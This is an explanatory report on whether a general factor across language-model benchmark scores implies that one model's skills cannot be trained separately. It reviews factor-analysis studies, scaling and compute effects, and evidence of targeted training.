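# Does a general factor across language models mean that one model's skills cannot be trained apart?

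## What is the question, and why might someone think skills rise only together?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous collections of text, and often images and audio, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Developers and outside testers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems, such as competition mathematics questions or faulty programs to repair. Each benchmark targets a particular skill, but scores on different benchmarks are correlated across models. A model that beats another at mathematics usually also beats it at coding and reading charts. A single statistical dimension, the general factor, therefore summarises much of the difference between models.

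A general factor describes how scores vary across a population of models. How training one model on one skill affects its other skills is a separate question. Some readers treat the two as the same and infer that a developer can only raise or lower all of a model's skills together. If they are right, nobody can plan to push some AI skills ahead while holding others back.

Recent releases show why someone might think skills rise only together. Google launched Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen diverse benchmarks on which the model led the field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, begins its essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* with that table. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced gains in coding, reasoning and vision, along with progress in robotics and solutions to two open problems in the physics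 of black holes. Some of the scores appear in *“话痨”Fable 5.2* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews. Robot control and chart reading have little obvious in common, yet both improved in the same release, from 27.6% to 64.9% for control of a simulated robot and from 44.8% to 73.4% for chart reading. The score on a test of operating a computer rose less, from 83.5% to 89.3%.

### From a table of scores to a factor

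To compute a correlation across models, an analyst collects every model with a score on both of two benchmarks and measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Using rank correlation, a variant that considers only the order of the models, Epoch AI found a median of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all, or nearly all, pairs of tests correlate positively. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one among six well-known benchmarks, where all 15 pairs correlated positively.

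All of these are between-model correlations. Each data point is a different model, and the calculation never follows one model through its training.

A small table shows how such data can produce a factor. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the documentation for a family of openly downloadable models, gives the scores of five Gemma 4 models and one older Gemma 3 model. This report adds the last column, calculated from the other four by the arithmetic below.

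| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | Agent tasks (Tau2) | Images (MMMU Pro) | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.2 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 88.3 | 77.1 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.5 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 1.42 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.5 | 52.0 | 42.2 | 52.6 | −0.99 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 37.5 | 44.0 | 24.5 | 44.2 | −2.01 |
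| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 49.7 | −2.68 |

The analyst begins by putting the benchmarks on a common scale: subtract each benchmark's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. In mathematics the average is 59.3 and the standard deviation 26.8, so the top score of 89.2 becomes +1.12. Call the four standardised scores of a model z₁ to z₄. The next step is to look for four weights, whose squares add up to 1, that make the weighted sum

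c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

vary as much as possible from model to model. That sum is the first principal component, a common estimate of the general factor. Here the best weights are almost equal, about 0.50 for mathematics, coding and agent tasks and 0.49 for images, so the component is close to a plain average.

A benchmark's loading is a measure of how strongly its score moves with the factor. In this calculation it is simply the correlation between the benchmark and c: 0.99 for each of the three text benchmarks and 0.97 for images. Square the loadings, average them, and the result is the share of "variance explained", in this case about 97%. Knowing one number for each model, in other words, lets an analyst reconstruct nearly the whole table. The small remainder is the residual. Gemma 3 27B has the lowest score in three columns but beats the smallest Gemma 4 model on images, 49.7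 to 44.2, and no single ranking can reproduce both facts. (Google tested Gemma 3 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may account for some of its weakness in mathematics and coding.)

Six models from one company, most of which differ mainly in size, are an unusually simple case. Rankings across companies are less consistent. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by more than ten points on SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, but scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. In larger collections of models, the first component explains from about half of the variance, in Epoch AI's data, to 90%, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

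Many researchers use factor analysis instead of principal components. Their model for each benchmark is

z = λg + u

where g is the factor, which all the benchmarks share, λ the benchmark's loading, and u whatever belongs to that benchmark alone, including noise. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives the reason for preferring it: a principal component soaks up some benchmark-specific noise along with the shared part, while a common factor takes only the variance that benchmarks share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out how similar the two methods otherwise are; the main difference is that factor analysis gives every benchmark its own error term. Under either method analysts commonly decide how many dimensions to keep by parallel analysis. They run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the dimensions that are larger than chance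 would produce.

The general factor, g, is a line fitted through a set of points, each of which represents one model. The name can lead readers to think of g as something inside a model, but the mathematics doesn't establish that.

### What training does

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across a vast body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation more likely. Pretraining data are broad. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind lists web documents in more than 140 languages, computer code, mathematical text and images.

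Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developer collects example requests with good responses and trains the model to produce similar responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the successful ones, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. The reward can be for writing a program that passes its tests or for solving a mathematics problem correctly. Both methods let the developer choose what to train for, and both are part of post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, developers increasingly improve models at this stage by refining them for specific tasks.

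Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data the model processes. A developer who uses more compute on the same broad mixture of data gives the model more training on everything in the mixture, which is one ordinary way many scores can rise at once.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the inference from the factor to the single dial looks like this:

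1. One factor explains most of the differences in benchmark scores between models. (Statistical.)
2. That factor reflects one underlying ability, which produces the scores. (Causal.)
3. Training changes a model's skills only by changing that ability. (Causal.)
4. So developers cannot train one skill apart from the others. (Causal: the conclusion.)

Researchers can check premise 1 from the models' scores. Premise 2 is a claim about what happens inside each model, and premise 3 is a claim about what happens when someone intervenes on it. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is only evidence for premise 2, so a larger factor does not by itself make the argument more valid.

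The step from 1 to 2 is easy to take without noticing. Epoch AI, summarising its correlations for a general audience, wrote that they point to "a common factor driving AI capabilities", and "driving" is a causal word. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly goes from finding a single factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models to concluding that many benchmarks "measure the same underlying construct", which may be true. In an early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) were more cautious. They called their factor "artificial general ability" but declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests were too similar. In their subtitle, they ask whether the pattern indicates intelligence or achievement. In psychology, achievement means what someone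 has learned from instruction, and a model that has studied every subject could do well on every test without a single ability behind its results.

In premise 3, skills that rise "only together" need not rise equally. Suppose premises 2 and 3 hold in their simplest form, with each skill equal to its loading times g plus a constant. If training raises g by some amount, each skill rises by that amount times its own loading. Mathematics might gain twice as much as translation, but that ratio would have to be the same whatever the developer trained on. Fable 5.2's gains of 37 points in robot control and 6 points in computer use therefore don't refute the argument. The loadings may differ, and the computer-use score started at 83.5%, which left it little room to rise. It would count against the argument if the ratio changed, with one course of training mainly raising mathematics and another, on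 the same starting model, mainly raising translation. In this report, within-model malleability means how far training can change one skill of a given model, or of one planned training run, without changing its other skills in fixed proportion.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Epoch AI describes the disagreement in terms of two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't improve the others. But developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI calls this an "everything at once" strategy.

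It adds that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, a developer with more money, data and compute than its rivals uses them to improve every skill, so its model scores higher across the benchmarks, as it would if a single factor raised every skill.

Everyday experience gives the deep world a good deal of support. Epoch AI recalls that in the early years of language models, models trained to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. More recently, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks; the model's skill at finding security flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic on a model's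 better control of physical robots "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". That model also beat most systems built specifically for robots on a simulated-robot benchmark. From the outside, these results look very much like one ability applied to different tasks.

These cases show that training in one skill can improve another, but they don't establish premise 3, which says that training can work only this way. Finding a security flaw mostly involves reading code closely, so a gain there after training in coding is not very surprising on either view. A model with no explicit training on a given robot task may still have practised many similar ones.

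AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is a familiar example from the contingent world. It was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which shows that very high skill can exist without general skill, though AlphaGo was not a language model. Developers' spending is more telling. Epoch AI notes that they invest heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments that imitate the work of particular industries. If improving one skill improved all the others, a company would have less reason to buy data for each. But Epoch AI concedes that this data might also improve performance far outside those industries.

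A model can also be strong at one skill and weak at another. Heise online reports that general-purpose models that excel in complex settings can fail at counting objects. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in written versions of the same situations, but in the simulation they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the results do show that competence in text can fail to carry over to a physical version of the task.

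Google DeepMind's account of its own training data could support either the view that skills can be trained apart or the view that they rise together. It lists code and mathematics as separate kinds of data, as if each trained its own skill. But according to the same account, the mathematical text teaches logical reasoning, which should help well beyond mathematics.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view. After removing the general dimension from its data, it found a weaker pattern on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. They were strong at agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding and suggests that a developer's priorities affect its models' capability profile, meaning their strengths and weaknesses apart from overall level. However, the pattern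 was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

The two worlds would differ in how future progress happens. If skills share a common source, improving one also improves the rest, including skills that nobody has paid to improve. In the contingent world, according to Epoch AI, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", and models keep improving at all skills only while revenue and investment keep growing.

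Epoch AI suggests distinguishing these answers with scores after all, by finding an untainted benchmark for some unusual skill and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot say which skills are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would skew any collection of unusual tests towards the contingent answer.

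## How strong is the general factor across language models?

The argument's first premise is that one factor explains most of the differences in benchmark scores. Researchers began testing this in 2023, and their results have generally supported it. They disagree about how large the factor is and how many smaller factors accompany it, largely because they have analysed different models on different benchmarks.

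### Two early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed language models' test scores the way psychologists analyze people's. It used published scores for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a standard collection of language tests. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56.

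A factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks found that one factor was too few. Three fitted best: comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling", which is skill at predicting the next word of ordinary text. Together the three explained 82% of the variance, but this figure does not measure the size of a general factor. The three abilities also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning but only 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. The sample of models was small for that many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second analysis, using Bayesian methods that cope better with small samples, produced much the same three groups.

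Burnell and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If every ability were the general factor times a positive loading, instruction tuning would correlate with all of them in the same direction. They infer that a change that improves one ability might impair another. But the tuned and untuned models also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the correlations what tuning did to any one model.

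A year later, the 2024 journal version of *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Many were near copies of one another, so they removed duplicates until 591 remained. All 66 pairs of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the language models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

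Ilić and Gignac tried several models before arriving at that number. They expected a general factor and four narrower ones, but that model gave impossible results. Parallel analysis, which compares the test data with random data, suggested a single factor, but a single-factor model fitted poorly. The model that fitted had a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. In earlier research they cite, parallel analysis picked the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time. Finding one factor this way is therefore good evidence of a large first factor but weak evidence that there is no second.

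The tests were also fairly similar. Nine of the 12 scores came from one benchmark, MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. Long tests probably also raised the correlations, because a score based on hundreds of questions contains little random error. Among the six shortest tests, with 52 questions or fewer each, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

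### Newer models, newer benchmarks

Most of those early models would look weak today, and developers have since replaced many of the tests, but the correlations are still positive. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks, using only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common. (It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) The median rank correlation was 0.73. Benchmarks from the same category, such as two coding tests, correlated only slightly more strongly (a median of 0.79) than benchmarks from different categories (0.68).

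Epoch AI separately ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance, and no single subject dominates it. The twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of its total weight all have positive weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

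The largest recent factor analysis gives a higher figure, 75% of the variance. For *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, researchers at the Korean university KAIST collected scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis again pointed to one factor. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it, so the factor accounts for more than half of the variation in each (0.76 squared is 0.58).

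These percentages come from different methods and aren't directly comparable. A rough conversion is possible, though. Suppose an analyst standardises p tests whose average correlation is r and gives all of them the same weight. The weighted sum then captures a share of the total variance equal to

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

For 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, the formula gives 58% of the variance. The first principal component's share must be at least this large, because it uses the weights that explain the most variance.

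| Source | Models | Tests | Typical correlation | Reported result | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, 82% together | At least 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor, 65.6%, and a smaller one | At least 75% |
| Epoch AI, correlations | 5 or more per pair | 17 | 0.73 | No factor analysis | About 75% |
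| Epoch AI, components | Those with 8 or more scores | Created since 2023 | Not given | First component, about half | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Not given | One factor, 75% | At least 75% |

By this measure, even the data that Burnell and colleagues described with three factors contain a large general dimension. Epoch AI's component analysis is the exception. Benchmarks that correlate at 0.73 should yield a first component that explains about 75% of the variance, but Epoch AI found only half when it used a different selection of benchmarks and models.

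### Why the share varies so much

The range of models matters a great deal. Take two benchmarks that both depend on the general factor g, each with some variation u of its own, and let the loadings be 1 for simplicity. Their correlation is

variance of g / (variance of g + variance of u)

If the variance of g is three times that of u, the correlation is 0.75. Suppose that dropping the weakest and strongest models halves the standard deviation of g, which cuts its variance to a quarter, and leaves the variance of u the same. The correlation then drops to 0.43, even though the remaining models and the benchmarks haven't changed.

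Real collections of models differ in how wide a range they cover. Epoch AI's data for METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI points out that models this far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, because general capability rises with training compute and release date. Fiction.liveBench, which tests the understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that different benchmarks can rank the models differently. A strong factor across six years of models is therefore weak evidence of how closely skills go together among models released around the same time.

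The strength of the general factor also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* comes from only six, and nearly all standard benchmarks test some mixture of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The KAIST researchers gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology, and the combined score still correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one component, a picture puzzle that involves choosing the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at just 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the true correlation could be much higher. Still, including more tests like this puzzle would probably make the first factor smaller.

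Another of their tests shows that two models can differ widely in a skill that text benchmarks don't reveal. In this game, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid pointless searches. In the harder version, Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.98 when the boxes came as text. When the boxes came as images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.005.

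Saturation, when most models score near the maximum on a test, can distort estimates of the general factor in either direction. Once every strong model scores 95% or more, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the test's correlations with harder tests weaken. An easy test can also make models look more alike than they are, because it doesn't measure the harder things the better models can do. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI used rank correlations, which don't require a linear relationship between scores. Within each of these collections, the models did not all have the same preparation for the tests, so some scores may also reflect practice.

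Testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, but a principal component analysis needs a complete table. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If those models share the model's general level, the filled-in scores will follow the overall pattern and make the first component look larger. Poor matches add noise and shrink it. Dropping incomplete benchmarks avoids this problem but leaves a narrower set of tests. A correlation based on five models is also very uncertain.

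These results make it hard to defend any single percentage as the strength of the general factor. The factor is large in all of these collections, but its share of the variation depends on which models and tests are included. That share also does not measure how much of the remaining variation a developer could change.

### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's second component suggests that premise 1 is incomplete, because the variation outside the general factor is not all noise. The component has positive weights on simulated office work (0.42), two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and a factory-building video game (0.33). It has negative weights on questions about videos (−0.35), a test of visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus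 4, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini both score low on the component, so it captures something other than overall ability. It is uncorrelated with the first component by construction. Its statistical significance is borderline, so it may not be real. The method for filling in missing scores may also have exaggerated it, because a Claude model's nearest neighbours are likely to be other Claude models, and borrowing their scores would make the family look more uniform.

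Two models that did not exist when Epoch AI first described the pattern offer a partial check on it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks Epoch AI's index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. This difference roughly fits the pattern. One pair of models is thin evidence, but it makes it somewhat less likely that the pattern is a statistical fluke.

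In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills. These include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. Most of the apparent conflict with the finding of a single dominant factor comes from the limits of what factor analysis can determine.

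In matrix form, the method approximates the table of correlations R as

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Λ holds the loadings, with a row for each task and a column for each factor, and Ψ holds the variance specific to each task. An analyst can rotate the factors, as one might turn the axes of a graph, by replacing Λ with ΛT, where T is a rotation. Because TTᵀ is the identity matrix, ΛΛᵀ stays exactly the same. The data fit both versions equally well.

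For example, suppose task A has loadings of 0.8 on a general factor and 0.3 on a second factor, and task B has loadings of 0.8 and −0.3. Their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes A's loadings to about 0.78 and 0.35, and B's to about 0.35 and 0.78. The correlation is still 0.55, but the factors now represent two skills, one mainly for each task, instead of a general factor and a second one.

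Maimon and colleagues used a rotation called varimax, which favors solutions where each factor belongs mainly to a few tasks. Their eight skills could therefore coexist with a strong general factor in the same data. Neither description is much evidence about whether training can separate skills, because the choice between them is partly a matter of convenience.

The number eight is also open to question. The researchers kept any factor that explained more variance than a single task, and they aimed for the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. The first rule is lenient, since more than a dozen dimensions would pass it in a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns. However, when the team removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors re-emerged with only a small shift. The team presents eight as a useful level of detail and doesn't claim that it is the only correct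 one.

They also repeated the analysis with principal components. The first component matched their general factor, but the remaining components had limited agreement with their other factors. The general factor therefore depends less on the choice of method than the more specific skills do.

The skills reflected the difficulty of the tasks as much as their subject. Tasks that most models do well on, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, fell under the factor for general language understanding. Harder tests of medical and legal knowledge formed a separate factor. This is another reason to expect the general factor in a fixed set of benchmarks to look stronger or weaker as models improve.

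### Signs of targeted training

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon and colleagues report that on seven of the eight skills, the best models were those whose training matched the skill, and size mattered little. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B led on specialised knowledge. The researchers attribute this to synthetic medical, legal and technical questions that larger models had generated. Phi-4 led on precision, followed by small models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and all three were trained on carefully worked chains of mathematics and logic. The exception was truthful instruction-following, where size correlated with the score at 0.72, mainly because of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

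If the account is right, developers were already building distinct capability profiles while the general factor remained large. But the researchers arrived at this interpretation after seeing which models scored highest, and they did not test it by training two copies of a model on different data and comparing them. The open models they tested ranged only from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, so the comparison provides limited evidence about size. Some details are also doubtful. For example, they put Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 7 billion parameters, though they note elsewhere that the sizes of commercial models are mostly undisclosed.

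A model's score on a rotated factor also might not reflect its overall ability at the tasks involved. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model, scored highest on the graduate-level reasoning factor, ahead of much larger models, but Pythia-Chat-7B might not beat those models on a graduate exam. Because the other seven factors account for their own share of each task, the score is closer to a measure of how strong a model is at such reasoning relative to its other skills. High scores identify models that are unusually strong in one area relative to their others, and unusual training is a plausible cause.

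### What an overall score can hide

For someone choosing between models, the differences that the general factor doesn't explain can matter more than the factor itself. Maimon and colleagues describe two models with almost identical ratings, 1322 and 1316, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The two models had quite different profiles across the eight skills.

The leading models of November 2026 also ranked differently on some specific tasks than they did overall. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the overall index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher at building interactive 3D scenes, by 1318 points to 1271, and on a preliminary robotics test, by 79 to 75. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also beat Fable 5.2 on the robotics test, with 78, even though its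 overall score of 57 put it behind at least four other models.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. The original test had 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are the top two models on Epoch AI's general index. But when Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested them and four other models on Epoch AI's work, none met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees.

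## How much of the factor is scale, compute and release date?

Large models trained with a lot of compute usually do well on every benchmark, and so do recent models. The general factor might therefore measure little more than how many resources a developer put into each model, and when. If so, high-scoring models have resources in common, rather than the shared ability that the argument's second premise requires.

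Researchers test this idea by predicting each score from scale, subtracting the prediction, and checking whether the residuals still correlate. The result depends on whether they measure scale by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or compute.

### Within a family, skills rise in step

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 base models, which are pretrained models that have not been fine-tuned. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance across benchmarks in knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other areas. The first three together explained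 about 97%.

The team then compared these components with training compute, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads in training.) For a model m in family f, they propose

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

where S_m is the model's position on the components, C_m its compute, ν_f the family's starting point and θ_f the distance the family moves for each step up in log compute. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Within families, this straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component. It worked even for StarCoder, a family trained on computer code, and BLOOM, which is multilingual. The second and third components generally followed straight lines too. Many families have only three to five sizes, though, and a line fits so few points easily.

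Within one family, then, a model's compute alone gives a close estimate of its position on all three components. But θ_f, which is specific to each family, has a separate entry for each component, so the same increase in compute can improve programming more in one family and general knowledge more in another. Ruan and colleagues describe families as differing only in how efficiently they convert compute into capabilities, but their equation lets that efficiency vary by capability.

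The models in a family share a training recipe, so their scores differ mainly because the models differ in size. Scores on different skills would be correlated within a family even if a different recipe could train those skills separately.

### Subtracting model size

Ryan Kearns tested the link with size more directly in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Earlier factor analyses had left size out, and Kearns suspected that their dominant factors were stand-ins for it. The thesis uses 4,395 open models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Their scores come from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which are multiple-choice puzzles such as spotting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking items as people swap them.

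For each subtask, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts the score from the number of parameters, n, and nothing else:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(log n − β)])

Here c is the score a model would get by guessing, which is 0.5 when there are two options. The S-shaped curve starts near c for tiny models, is halfway between c and 1 when log n equals β, and flattens out near 1. The value of α sets how steep the middle is. Size was a moderate predictor, explaining 52% of the variation on the best-fitting subtask and only 12% on the worst, a logic puzzle about who is lying.

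Kearns then subtracted each model's predicted score from its actual score and correlated the residuals. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. In the scree plots, which show how much variance each component captures, the first component's value fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis supported five factors before the subtraction and six after.

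Parameter count accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation, and most of the general factor remains without it. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis's conclusion that the dominant factor is "illusory" and a proxy for scale.

The conclusion rests mainly on a second analysis, in which Kearns builds size into the factor model. The "structured capabilities" model keeps the hidden capabilities of an ordinary factor model and places scale above them:

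capability = w log n + individual variation

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

Each capability has its own w, so extra size can raise one more than another. In the model, scale is an input to several separate capabilities and is not itself a capability.

In the ordinary model, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the factors account for together, and it had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. In the structured model, three smaller factors replaced it, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns's structured model adds size, but it also transforms the scores to straighten out the S-shaped curve. The thesis also reports a version with transformed scores and no size variable, and its three largest factors explain 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the split, so the breakup is not strong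 evidence that the factor was only size. All these versions also let the factors correlate, so a general dimension could persist in those correlations.

The three factors improve at different model sizes. The first, which covers simple counting and parsing, improves earliest. The second covers reasoning steps and tasks such as recognising sarcasm. The third, keeping track of several changes in a row, appears mostly in the largest models. A developer who only enlarged a model would improve these skills one after another, so finding several factors does not prove that a developer can change them separately.

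A prediction test gives clearer evidence that the factor is not just size. Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask and tested it on the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant, but parameter count did worst on all 19 subtasks. If the factor were just parameter count, parameter count should have predicted the scores about as well as the other two methods.

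Something besides parameter count must make a model good at many of these puzzles at once. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on, how good that text was and what their developers did after pretraining.

### Raw compute and effective compute

Compute takes in the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so it should explain more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much more, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. They converted each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, and fitted

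log-odds = constant + β log(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term is the same for every model released in the same period and captures progress shared across the field. The developer term captures what a company does better or worse than others with the same compute, the "secret sauce" in the title. The remaining variation is specific to the individual model.

Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models, developers about 14%, individual models about 47%, and shared progress the remaining 7%, roughly. Among ten major developers, compute's share was 45%.

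Shared progress works like extra compute. In the fitted model, multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds, and being released in the last period instead of the first adds 0.69. The later release date therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. Compute adjusted in this way is called effective compute.

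The same conversion turns the other terms into multiples of compute. Microsoft's models performed as if they had about 60 times the compute of similar models from small developers. Within a single developer, after adjusting for date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. Raw compute varied even more, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th.

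Mertens and colleagues also report that scale accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is the share of the very best models' scores that comes from the compute term in the equation, whereas the 32% is the share of the differences among 809 models of all kinds that scale explains. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top models at the start and end of the period, compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. (GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, but the pattern held when the team dropped models with such estimates.) A general factor computed from flagship models over several years will therefore reflect compute much more than one computed from small models released in the same season.

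A single quantity may still drive every skill if that quantity is effective compute, which reflects good data and clever engineering as well as raw compute. In that case, a model would be equally efficient at every skill, and the spread between efficient and inefficient models should be about the same on any test. When the team repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the spread grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics specifically. Noisier scores could also widen the spread, so the comparison is only suggestive.

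Each share applies to a single benchmark, so the shares are not a breakdown of the general factor. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering.

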